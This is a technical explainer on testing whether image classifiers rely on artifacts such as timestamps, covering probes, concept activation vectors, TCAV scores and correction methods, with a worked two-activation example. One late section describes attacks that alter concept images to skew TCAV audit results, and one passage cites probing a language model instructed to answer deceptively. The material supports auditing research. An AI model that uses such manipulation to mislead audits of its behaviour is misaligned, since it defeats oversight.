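# Measuring whether an image classifier uses an artifact direction

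## What it means for a classifier to use an artifact

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as melanoma or harmless mole. Training adjusts the network until its answers agree with the labels on a large set of example images, and the network can learn any feature that improves this agreement. Suppose one clinic's camera prints the date in the corner of its pictures, and this clinic contributes many of the melanoma images. The printed date then predicts melanoma in the training data, although it has nothing to do with the disease. An artifact is a feature like this, irrelevant to the task but correlated with a class in the training images. Artifacts are also called shortcuts, or Clever Hans features, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.

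Artifacts are common in medical images. ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs used to train and compare skin-cancer classifiers, includes images with rulers, band-aids and surgical skin markings. A classifier that relies on these artifacts can still score well on test images from the same collection, because the artifacts correlate with the diagnosis there too. Its accuracy can drop on images from other sources, where that correlation may not hold.

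Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, created a controlled version of the problem. They printed a timestamp onto 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained three standard networks on the modified dataset. Because they could print the same timestamp onto any other image, they could test directly whether a network had come to depend on it. A ResNet-18 classified 84% of clean test images correctly, but only 54% when every test image had the timestamp. An auditor of a real classifier often cannot edit the images so cleanly and examines the network's internal activations instead. However, those activations can encode information about a timestamp that has no effect on the network's output.

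### Layers, probes and the artifact direction

A network of this sort is a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Pick one layer. For an image x it produces a list of m numbers, the activations, written a(x). Everything after that layer is the head, written g, so that the whole classifier is

f(x) = g(a(x)).

Here f(x) is the score of a single class, such as melanoma. If no connection skips the chosen layer, the image affects the score only through a(x).

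The standard tool for inspecting a(x) is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict from the activations whether the timestamp is present. The network stays frozen. If the probe does much better than guessing on new images, the activations contain information about whether the timestamp is present.

Most work in this area also assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a network typically has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each concept has to be a combination of neurons. Some methods drop this assumption, for example by representing a concept as a region with a curved boundary. Under the assumption, the artifact direction h is the vector that points from the activations of images without the artifact to those of images with it. An estimate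 of such a direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV), and there are two common ways to compute one.

The older way is to take the weights of a linear classifier. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the activations of n images, and t the column of labels that mark which images contain the artifact. With ridge regression as the classifier, the estimate is the h that solves

minimise over h and b: ‖t − Ah − b‖² + λ‖h‖²,

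where b is an offset and λ sets how strongly the fit favours small weights. Researchers more often use a linear support vector machine, which changes the loss and leaves the idea as it is. Pahde and colleagues call the result a filter CAV.

Their own proposal, the pattern CAV, turns the regression round. It predicts the activations from the label:

minimise over h and b: ‖A − thᵀ − b‖², which gives h = cov[a, t] / var[t].

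For a binary label coded 0 and 1 this is simply the mean activation of the images with the artifact minus the mean activation of the images without it. (Coding the label −1 and +1 halves the vector and leaves its direction alone.)

The weights that best detect a timestamp can differ from the direction in which the timestamp moves the activations. Suppose one activation equals t + z and another equals z, where t represents the timestamp and z is an unrelated property such as skin tone. Printing a timestamp on a picture moves the activations along (1, 0), and the difference of means recovers this direction if z has the same average in pictures with and without timestamps. The best classifier for detecting the timestamp subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel z, so its weights are (1, −1). Pahde and colleagues found the same difference in trained networks, where filter CAVs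 separated the two groups better and pattern CAVs lay closer to the true direction.

The proviso about z matters when, for example, timestamps occur only on melanomas. The difference of means between timestamped images and all the rest will then contain a large melanoma component as well as the timestamp. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) avoids this in its worked example by taking both groups from the same class.

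### Encoding and use

The network encodes the artifact at a layer if a probe can recover the artifact from the activations there. It uses the artifact if its output changes when the artifact changes and everything else stays fixed.

For a linear head g(a) = w·a + b, moving the activations by h changes the output by w·h. When w and h are at right angles, the change is zero, however large h is and however well a probe detects it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difference between detection and use with a toy task in which points differ in colour and shape. Classifying colour and classifying shape can require the same two features with different weights. A probe for shape will then succeed on features learned for colour, because training the probe fits new weights, even though shape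 plays no part in the colour decision. The paper was responding to an earlier argument that disease classifiers risk relying on a patient's race because race is decodable from the classifiers' features.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a linear classifier detects ten findings after a patient attribute is removed from the frozen activations of large pretrained models. The removal subtracts whatever part of the activations a linear regression can predict from the attribute. The paper scores both the attribute probes and the finding classifier by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, the highest of any attribute, but removing sex lowered the finding classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder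 to decode, at 0.774, yet removing it lowered the AUROC the most, by 0.018. The finding classifier is retrained after each removal, so the procedure measures whether the attribute helps a new classifier, which is slightly different from whether an existing head depends on it. Artifacts can show the same gap between encoding and use. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) found that a skin-lesion network encoded an inserted microscope artifact in its early layers although the artifact was absent from its training data.

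The general argument against inferring use from probe accuracy comes from research on language. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They train a linear probe for the property, project the activations onto the nullspace of the probe's weights, and train a new probe on the result. They repeat this until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they run the rest of the network on the remaining activations.

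Elazar and colleagues tested six grammatical properties in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), the probe reached 92%, and removing the property cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%. Removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so the loss came mostly from which directions they removed and only a little from how many. For the start of a phrase, the probe reached 85%, against 59% for guessing, and removal left word accuracy at 94%, a fifth of a point higher than before. Across the six properties, probe accuracy showed no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.871). Six is a very small number for a correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence, although removing them did lower accuracy by about one point when the test was repeated on words hidden from BERT.

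If removing a property has no effect, that does not prove the network doesn't use it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same procedure to a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One of the properties it removed was the label the model was supposed to predict, yet performance hardly changed. The model must have been using something equivalent to that label, so the activations probably held the information redundantly and the procedure removed too little of it.

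Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if a probe finds it but the model does not rely on it. On their account, decodability is necessary for use, because a head cannot respond to information that its input lacks, but it is not sufficient. They also found that one property can have more than one functional encoding. BERT encoded grammatical number in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, so a direction estimated on nouns would have missed the encoding for verbs.

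*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of a single direction in Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The direction comes from a probe that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Removing the whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18% of statements. The paper also breaks the activations into 16,384 learned features and removes 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6% to 7% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high both for alignment and for the gradient of the model's output flipped 12%, and removing 16 random ones flipped fewer than 1%. Removing a direction can therefore change a model's answers much more often than removing the features most aligned with it. The study covers one model, one layer and one task, but the order of these effects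 was the same across five random seeds.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the general point in terms of causal inference. How well a concept can be decoded is a statistical association, and how much the output changes after an intervention is an effect. Even a very accurate probe therefore does not establish that the concept affects the output.

### Measuring use on the image itself

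For an artifact that someone can draw onto a picture, the most direct measurement leaves the activations alone. Let φ(x) be the image x with the timestamp printed on it. The insertion effect is

f(φ(x)) − f(x),

the change in the output when the artifact is added and nothing else is. Anders and colleagues define a classifier's sensitivity to an artifact in nearly this way, as the average size of that change over images that lack the artifact. Taking the size discards the sign, which is worth keeping if one wants to know whether a timestamp argues for melanoma or against it.

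Biased-test accuracy measures the same effect as the share of test images the classifier still gets right after the researcher inserts the artifact into images of every class. In the timestamp experiment, clean accuracy was 84% and biased-test accuracy was 54%. A related test varies the artifact at random instead of inserting the same one into every image. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) put grey squares in the corners of handwritten digit images. The shade of the squares depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, while the same network scored 96% on the test without the squares.

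Biased-test accuracy is a coarser measure than the insertion effect, because a large change in the classifier's output can leave the predicted class the same, and a tiny change can switch it.

Both measurements have problems. Insertion should change only the artifact, but a label pasted over part of a lesion destroys the pixels underneath. Insertion can also change too little: Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) noticed in *From Hope to Safety* that a black timestamp on a dark background barely alters the picture, so the average over many images includes some that hardly changed. For the band-aids and rulers that occur naturally in ISIC 2019, Pahde and colleagues cut the object out of one photograph and pasted it into another, using masks estimated by a program, and they concede that the masks contain errors. These are flaws in carrying out the right experiment, and the insertion effect is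 still the closest available measure to the definition of use. It is therefore the natural standard for judging measures that use only activations.

### The artifact and the direction can come apart

Measures based on h ask a narrower question than the insertion effect does. Write Δa for the change that inserting the timestamp makes in the activations, a(φ(x)) − a(x). The insertion effect is then g(a + Δa) − g(a), and it depends on the whole of Δa. With h scaled to length 1, that change splits into two parts:

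Δa = (Δa·h)h + r,

where r is whatever h fails to capture. Ablation, which removes the component of the activations along h (or sets it to a fixed value) and reruns the head, acts on the first part only. So does patching, which replaces that component with its value from another image. The head remains free to respond to r. And r need not be small. If h has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with Δa, which sounds like good agreement, r is still √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 times as long as Δa.

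A single direction seldom holds all of a model's information about a property. In the BERT experiments, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions before linear probes could no longer detect the start of a phrase, a property with only two values. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined a method meant to remove race, gender or age from a vision-language model by replacing 100 of the 512 numbers in each image representation, and found that a linear probe lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Linear removal can also leave information that a nonlinear model can recover. After Kim and colleagues subtracted the linear part of sex and race from their X-ray activations, a small neural network still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91.

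So a classifier can stop depending on h and still use the timestamp by another route. It can also stop using the artifact at one layer because an earlier layer has already used it, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain their phrase boundary result. Conversely, if the estimate of h contains some information about melanoma as well as the timestamp, removing it will change the output of a classifier that has never depended on timestamps. Comparing against random directions doesn't control for this, since they contain little information about either. Elazar and colleagues instead gave the removed property back to the network as an explicit label, retrained the later layers, and checked whether the old performance returned. If it did not, they had removed more than the property.

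### Four ways to correct a classifier

The hardest test for these measures is a classifier that someone has tried to correct for an artifact. Four corrections are common in the literature, and each intervenes at a different point.

P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), due to Anders and colleagues, changes the activations each time the classifier runs and needs no training. With h of length 1 and z the mean activation of images without the artifact, it replaces a by

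a′ = a − (h·a)h + (h·z)h,

which gives every image the same, artifact-free value along h. The method assumes that everything else the head needs lies at right angles to h.

A-ClArC (augmentative class artifact compensation), from the same work, uses the same formula but sets z to the mean activation of images that contain the artifact. It applies the change to images of all classes during further training, so that a large value along h no longer indicates the class. After that training, the classifier runs without the change.

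RR-ClArC (right reason class artifact compensation) is the proposal of Dreyer and colleagues. It adds to the training loss the term

(∇g(a(x)) · h)²,

the square of the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activations take a tiny step along h. Layers up to the chosen one stay frozen, because h would otherwise lose its meaning during the training. The penalty can apply to one class alone, which is useful when a feature is an artifact for one class and legitimate for another, as digits are for a class called "digital clock".

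RRR (right for the right reasons), from Ross and colleagues, works on pixels and has no need of h. A mask M marks with a 1 each pixel d of image n that ought not to matter, and the training loss gains the term

λ Σₙ Σ_d (M_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)²,

where ŷ_nk is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for image n. The method requires someone to mark the artifact in the images, and it makes little sense for an artifact such as a general change in brightness, whose mask would cover the whole picture.

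In the comparison by Dreyer and colleagues, RR-ClArC recovered the most accuracy on the biased test set of the four methods, or tied for the most, in every setting. But none of the four formulas includes the insertion effect. P-ClArC fixes a coordinate, A-ClArC changes what the head sees in training, and RR-ClArC and RRR reduce a slope at the images they train on. Whether the classifier then responds less to a printed timestamp has to be tested for each method.

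### A classifier with two numbers

A network with only two activations gives an example that can be worked by hand. The first activation, a1, measures the lesion and equals 2 in the images considered here. The second, a2, responds to the artifact, a timestamp, and is 0 when the timestamp is absent and 3 when it is present. The difference of means is (0, 3), so the artifact direction, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1). A probe that checks whether a2 exceeds 1.5 detects the timestamp without error. Three different heads can follow this layer.

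| Head | Output | Timestamp absent | Timestamp present | Insertion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 + 2·max(0, a2 − 1) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | a1 + 4·min(1, max(0, a2 − 1)) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | a1 + 0.01·a2 | 2 | 2.03 | 0.03 |

The three classifiers encode the artifact identically, since the layer comes before the head, but they differ in how much they use it. If the classifier reports melanoma whenever the output exceeds 4, the timestamp changes the diagnosis under Head A and Head B. Under Head C, it could do so only for a lesion that already scored within 0.03 of the threshold. Strictly speaking, Head C uses the artifact too, because its output does change, so the sensible question about a real classifier is how much it uses the artifact.

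Head A and Head B give the same output on images with the timestamp, and also on images without it. Their outputs differ only when a2 is between 1 and 3 or above 3. In Head A, a2 has no effect up to 1, and above 1 the output rises by 2 per unit of a2 without limit. In Head B, the output also starts to rise at 1, but by 4 per unit, and it stays constant once a2 reaches 2. An image with the timestamp has a2 = 3, where Head A's output is still rising with a2 and Head B's is constant.

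## Directional derivatives and TCAV scores

A directional derivative requires no edited image and no rerun of the head, unlike the insertion effect, ablation and patching. Neural network training software computes the gradient it needs in a single backward pass. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), one of the most widely used ways to measure whether a classifier uses a concept, counts the signs of these derivatives.

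### The derivative along h

Move the activations a(x) a small distance ε along h. Activation i changes by εhᵢ, and each activation contributes its own slope times its own change, so

g(a(x) + εh) − g(a(x)) ≈ ε Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂g/∂aᵢ.

Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero makes the relation exact. The result is the directional derivative,

S(x) = ∇g(a(x)) · h.

The gradient ∇g depends on the image and the head, and h depends only on the artifact, so one backward pass per image is enough for any number of concepts. Each additional concept requires one more dot product per image.

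*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced S(x), the conceptual sensitivity of a class to a concept, in response to saliency maps. A saliency map shows the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel of one image, and a person has to guess what the bright pixels have in common, then do the same for the next image. S(x) is the derivative along the concept's direction, which gives a single number per image.

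### The TCAV score and its significance test

The TCAV score turns these numbers into one figure for a class. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the auditor collects striped images and random images, fits a filter CAV to their activations, and scales it to length 1. The auditor then computes S(x) for every zebra picture and counts:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

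Kim and colleagues interpret a TCAV score of 1 to mean that the concept pushes every image towards the class, 0 that it pushes every image away, and 0.5 that it has no consistent influence. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, stripes scored high for zebras and red for fire engines. The network's predictions of ping-pong balls were also sensitive to race, and its predictions of aprons to the concept "female", although no label in its training data named either concept. Sometimes as few as 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

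Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. TCAV therefore trains the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set of counterexamples. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean of the resulting scores differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that halves the significance threshold. The concept "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet but was excluded because it failed this test.

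A concept can pass this test with very little influence. Suppose 500 runs give an average score of 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3/√500 ≈ 0.013, so the average lies three standard errors above 0.5 and the concept counts as significant. The test also accounts only for variation from the random counterexamples. If every timestamped picture in the concept set shows a melanoma, all 500 vectors will contain the same melanoma component, and the scores will be consistent because of the melanoma rather than the timestamp.

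Pahde and colleagues summarise the score by its distance from 0.5,

delta-TCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|,

which runs from 0, usually read as no influence, to 0.5. They also change the images that enter the count. Kim and colleagues use every image of the class, whereas Pahde and colleagues use only images that contain the concept. For a rare artifact this matters a great deal, as the two-number classifier shows.

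### The scores of the two-number classifier

In that classifier, the directional derivative is the slope of the output with respect to the artifact activation, a2. The table lists this slope for images with the timestamp, where a2 = 3, next to the insertion effects found earlier.

| Head | Insertion effect | Directional derivative | TCAV score | delta-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
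| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

Head A and Head C get the same TCAV score, although the timestamp affects Head A more than a hundred times as much as Head C. This happens because the score depends on the sign of the derivative but not its size.

Head B has the opposite problem. It depends on the timestamp as much as Head A does, but its output is saturated at a2 = 3, so a tiny step along h does not change it and the derivative is 0. The TCAV score counts only derivatives greater than 0, so it is also 0, which is usually read as a strong push away from melanoma. delta-TCAV converts this score to 0.5, its maximum value. This correctly indicates that Head B uses the timestamp, but only by accident, because delta-TCAV would also give 0.5 to a head that did not depend on a2 at all.

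On images without the timestamp, a2 is 0, and both Head A and Head B have a derivative of 0. Suppose 1% of the melanoma images carry a timestamp, as in the modified ISIC 2019 dataset. Head A then has a positive derivative on 1% of all melanoma images, so its TCAV score is 0.01. An auditor would conclude that the timestamp lowers the melanoma output, but printing it on any of these images raises that output by 4.

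Derivatives of opposite sign can also cancel. A fourth head computes a1 + 5(a1 − 2)·a2, where the lesion activation a1 is 3 in half of the timestamped images and 1 in the other half. The derivative along the artifact is 5 in the first half and −5 in the second, and inserting the timestamp changes the output by 15 or −15. The TCAV score is 0.5 and delta-TCAV is 0, as if the timestamp had no influence.

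Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the size of the derivatives instead of their signs. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines the magnitude TCAV score as the mean derivative over the images that the network assigns to the class. Its significance test compares the concept's score with the score for random images. On the timestamped images, the score is 2 for Head A, 0 for Head B and 0.01 for Head C, so it separates Head A from Head C but still misses Head B. The score is also 0 for the fourth head, because the positive and negative derivatives cancel. Averaging their absolute values would give 5.

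### Scale, output and layer

Multiplying h by a positive number multiplies the derivative by the same number but does not change the TCAV score. Derivatives are therefore comparable between concepts only if all the vectors have the same length, which is why Kim and colleagues scale theirs to 1. Reversing h turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, unless some derivatives are exactly 0, and does not change delta-TCAV. Keeping the length of a pattern CAV can be useful, though. In the two-number classifier, the unscaled difference of means is (0, 3), the full shift that a timestamp causes, so the derivative along it is a linear estimate of the insertion effect. The estimates for Heads A, B and C are 6, 0 and 0.03, and the true effects are 4, 4 and 0.03.

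The directional derivative also depends on which output is differentiated. Kim and colleagues use the logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. With a single output z and the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the derivative of the probability is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit, so it has the same sign but can be much smaller. If z is Head A's output minus the threshold of 4, then on timestamped images z = 2 and p is 0.88, and the derivative is 2 for the logit but 0.21 for the probability. At z = 10 the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.00005, so any head looks saturated when the classifier is confident.

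With several classes even the sign can change. Write S_k for the derivative of the logit of class k. The derivative of that class's probability is

p_k (S_k − Σⱼ pⱼSⱼ),

which is positive only if the class's logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. Suppose a ruler raises the melanoma logit at a rate of 1 and the logit for a harmless mole at a rate of 3, and both classes have probability 0.5. The melanoma probability then falls at a rate of 0.5. An auditor who uses logits gets a TCAV score of 1 for melanoma, and one who uses probabilities gets 0. The second is closer to what the ruler does to the diagnosis.

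Changing the layer also changes the activations, h and the head. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the head is linear, g(a) = w·a + b, the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. The gradient is w for every image, so the derivative is w·h for every image, and the score is 1 if w·h is positive and 0 if it is not. The head is linear at the pooling layer of many common networks, including ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, where a single linear layer turns the pooled activations into logits. With a linear head and a single concept vector, delta-TCAV therefore equals 0.5 for every direction, even a random one or one at right angles to w.

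### When the direction is wrong

The results above assume the correct h. An estimate with an error e gives the derivative ∇g·h + ∇g·e, and the second term can be larger if the head responds strongly to the other features in the estimate. For example, a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the artifact direction of the two-number classifier has a remaining component of length 0.44 along the lesion activation, which every head multiplies by 1. For Head A, the derivative becomes 1.8 + 0.44 or 1.8 − 0.44, depending on which way the error points, and the TCAV score stays at 1. For Head B it becomes 0.44 or −0.44, and for Head C 0.45 or −0.43, so their scores depend on the direction of the error and hardly at all on the timestamp.

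Pahde and colleagues show the same failure in an experiment with two numbers per image. A linear classifier with weights (1, −1) separates class A from class B. Some images of class A contain an artifact that moves them along (1, 1). The dot product of the two vectors is 0, so the classifier does not use the artifact. They then add noise along a line and rotate that line through 180 degrees. At each angle, they fit a filter CAV and a pattern CAV to the images of class A with and without the artifact. The pattern CAV stays on (1, 1), and the derivative along it is correctly 0 at every angle. The filter CAV turns away from the noise, so the derivative along it is positive at some angles and negative at others.

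The paper also proves why. Rotate the picture so that the artifact lies along the first axis. Let the noise lie along (sin τ, cos τ), with some additional noise of variance σ² in every direction. Among weight vectors whose first entry is 1, the one with the least noisy output is

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)),

and both logistic regression and support vector machines favour it over the true direction (1, 0), because less noise makes the two groups easier to separate. With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1 the second entry is −0.83, and the filter CAV points 40 degrees away from the artifact. With τ = 135° the entry is +0.83. A classifier that responds only to the second axis would get a TCAV score of 0 at one of these angles and 1 at the other.

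Unequal activation scales cause a similar error. If one activation is multiplied by a thousand, the corresponding entry of a pattern CAV correctly grows by the same factor, but the activation's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor.

Pahde and colleagues measured how closely fitted CAVs align with Δa, the true shift that the artifact causes, by averaging the cosine similarity between each CAV and Δa. They did this at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older standard network, for timestamps on skin lesion images, brightened hand X-rays and drawings of birds. Pattern CAVs aligned more closely with Δa than filter CAVs did at every layer in all three cases. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the filter CAVs, but they remained less aligned than the pattern CAVs. When some images without the artifact were wrongly labeled as having it, the filter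 CAVs deteriorated quickly, while the pattern CAVs hardly changed.

Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a program that draws artificial birds from a stock of parts, to generate ten classes of birds. Each class was defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all other parts were random in every image. A network that classifies these birds correctly has to use the defining part, so its TCAV score for that part should differ from 0.5. The researchers computed delta-TCAV at the last convolutional layer and averaged it over the ten classes. With pattern CAVs, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 both reached the maximum of 0.5. Both scored lower with filter CAVs, although most of the linear classifiers used to compute those CAVs were more than 90% accurate on unseen images.

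The cause was visible in maps of the derivative. A convolutional layer has a grid of activations for different regions of the image, and S(x) is a sum over the whole grid. For images defined by a wing, the filter CAVs in VGG16 gave a positive contribution at the wing and many small negative ones elsewhere. The negative contributions were larger in total, so S(x) was below 0 even though the network must be using the wing in the positive direction.

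In ResNet-18, every kind of CAV got the maximum score of 0.5. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to poor localisation, because the derivative in that network is positive over the whole 7 × 7 grid. The theorem about linear heads suggests another explanation. Only pooling and a linear layer follow the last block of a ResNet-18, so if the activations came from there, any vector would have scored 0.5.

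A more general weakness of the FunnyBirds test is that every class in it uses its concept, so a measure that always returned the maximum would pass. delta-TCAV also ignores the sign of the derivative, so a CAV that gave a negative derivative on every image of a class would get the maximum score for that class. The two-dimensional experiment does include a case where the classifier doesn't use the concept, though only for a linear classifier, and its evidence against filter CAVs is strong.

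### Randomness in the concept vector

Even a good method of estimating h gives a slightly different vector for each sample of images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that more images do not always make the score steadier. The variance of the CAV itself falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images used to fit it. Model the estimated derivative for one image as a normal variable with mean μ, the true derivative, and variance σ²/N. The probability that the estimate is positive is

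Φ(√N · μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μ is 0, this is one half for every N. The image's vote in the TCAV score is then a coin flip, with a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. The derivative converges to 0 while its sign keeps changing.

For example, head B's gradient at a timestamped image is (1, 0), so the exact direction (0, 1) gives a score of 0. With an estimated direction (δ, 1), where δ is a small sampling error, the derivative is δ. Every image shares the same δ, so the score is 1 if δ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates no influence only as an average over many concept vectors, since a single vector can score 0 or 1 even when the concept has no influence.

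The usual remedy, which goes back to Kim and colleagues, is to fit several CAVs and average their scores. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV and point out that dividing N images into s groups makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If √N·μ/σ is 2, a single CAV fitted to all N images gives a positive derivative with probability 0.98, while each of four CAVs fitted to N/4 images does so with probability 0.84.

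α-TCAV fits one CAV to all the images and replaces the yes-or-no vote by a smooth one, Φ(α·S(x)). A large α brings back the ordinary score, and an α near 0 gives every image a vote of one half. The paper derives two settings. The first, α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, has the same average as Multi-TCAV with s groups and about a third less variance. The second, α = √N/σ, makes the vote equal to the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the estimate and no prior opinion. Since σ differs from image to image, the method estimates the covariance of the CAV once and projects it onto each image's gradient.

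This improves the estimate of the sign. When the true derivative is 0, the vote in the second setting is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It still varies from sample to sample, but its variance is 1/12 instead of the ordinary vote's 1/4. The size of the derivative affects the vote only relative to the sampling error. If the error is 0.01, Head C's derivative of 0.01 gets a vote of Φ(1) = 0.84. With a hundred times as many images, the error drops to 0.001 and the vote rises to almost exactly 1. A tiny influence measured precisely therefore gets almost the same score as a large one, and Head B remains saturated.

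The method used to compute the CAV also affects how much TCAV scores vary. Aslam and colleagues fitted 30 CAVs per concept for networks trained to recognise melanoma. In a ResNet-50, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.27 when the CAVs came from support vector machines and 0.11 when they came from the difference of means. They explain that a support vector machine depends on the few images closest to its boundary, which change with every random set, whereas a mean depends on all the images. On a synthetic dataset of geometric shapes, the gap between the two methods disappeared.

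### Disagreement between layers

TCAV scores for the same concept and class can differ between layers. In GoogLeNet, Kim and colleagues found that textures such as stripes influenced the score in early layers, while the signal for race in the ping-pong class grew towards the output. They regard scores near the output as the more direct measure of influence. These differences are not necessarily errors, since a network can finish using a texture in its early layers, as the earlier discussion of BERT suggested for phrase boundaries. But an auditor's conclusion can depend on which layer they test.

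Aslam and colleagues measured how much the choice of layer affects TCAV scores. They defined the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores over many pairs of concept and class. In three image networks, they compared the pooling layer with the five layers before it. With difference-of-means CAVs, the agreement was mostly above 0.75. E-TCAV therefore computes the score once at the pooling layer, with a single dot product, and uses it for the last few layers. This saved 12% to 32% of the computing time in their comparison.

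The exceptions are large. For a DenseNet-121 trained on photographs of faces, agreement was 0.20 with the layer directly before the pooling layer and 0.999 with the layer before that. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in a thousand classes, agreement fell from 1.00 at the nearest layer to 0.24 at the fifth. Support vector machines did better there, at 0.95 and 0.44, and the paper suggests that the difference of means may give a worse direction on such a complex task.

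Agreement between layers is also weak evidence that a score is right. Every score at the pooling layer is 0 or 1, so an earlier layer agrees perfectly whenever it reaches the same extreme, however small the underlying derivatives are. The paper included one check against an expected answer. About 99% of people with blond hair in the face photographs wear no necktie, so a network trained to detect blond hair might treat a necktie as evidence of other hair colours. The difference-of-means CAVs gave a necktie score of 1.00 for the non-blond class at every layer tested. Support vector machines gave 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.34 in the DenseNet's last layer before pooling, which is no different from chance. The correlation in the data makes it likely that the network relies on neckties, but nobody tested this by adding neckties to pictures.

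### Attacks on the concept images

Since h comes from a set of example images, whoever supplies them has some control over the score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* presents attacks that alter the concept examples but not the network. A small change to each striped picture changes its activations and therefore the CAV, and the derivative along the new vector can have a different sign. Repeating the fit with new random counterexamples gives little protection, because every run uses the same altered concept images, which shift all the vectors in the same direction.

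Kim and colleagues had considered the reverse case, in which someone tampers with the image to be classified rather than the concept images. They altered a noise image until the network classified it as a zebra with 100% confidence. TCAV scores for such images had a different distribution from those for real zebras, and they suggested that this difference could be used to detect tampering. This requires trustworthy concept images, which auditors have if they add the timestamps themselves but may not have if they rely on a set from the classifier's vendor.

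### Averaging the slope over gradual changes

Saturation is a problem of looking at a single point. The slopes along the whole path from a2 = 0 to a2 = 3 add up to the change in output,

g(a1, 3) − g(a1, 0) = ∫₀³ (∂g/∂a2) da2.

For Head A, the slope is 0 over the first unit and 2 over the remaining two, for a total change of 4. For Head B, the slope is 4 between 1 and 2 and 0 elsewhere, so the total change is also 4. The average slope is therefore 1.33 for both and 0.01 for Head C, the same order as the insertion effects.

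Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, apply this idea to the image itself, so their measure needs neither h nor access to the network's weights. They change one property of an image in many small steps, for example with an image-editing model that gradually darkens an animal's fur. They run the classifier on every version, estimate the slope at each step from neighbouring outputs, and average the absolute slopes. A result of 0.01 means that the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. To test for significance, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and count how often the result is at least as extreme.

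With only two versions of the picture, the measure reduces to the absolute insertion effect. The supplement to the published version, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, explains why intermediate steps help. An age classifier may raise its estimate as brown hair turns grey and lower it again as the hair turns white, because young people bleach their hair. The average absolute slope then reflects both changes, although the difference between the two ends is near 0. The differences between neighbouring steps also reveal sudden jumps in the output, where the derivative does not exist.

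One of the tests used an artifact, the colourful patches that appear in some collections of skin photographs, mostly next to harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler trained four kinds of network on data in which half of the harmless moles had a patch, and again on data without patches. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma pictures that the networks had classified correctly, using five patches per picture. A ResNet-18 scored 0.0053 after training on the biased data and 0.0006 after training on the clean data. For each of the other three networks, the two scores differed by a factor of at least 13. On average, adding the patches changed the biased ResNet-18's answer from melanoma to harmless.

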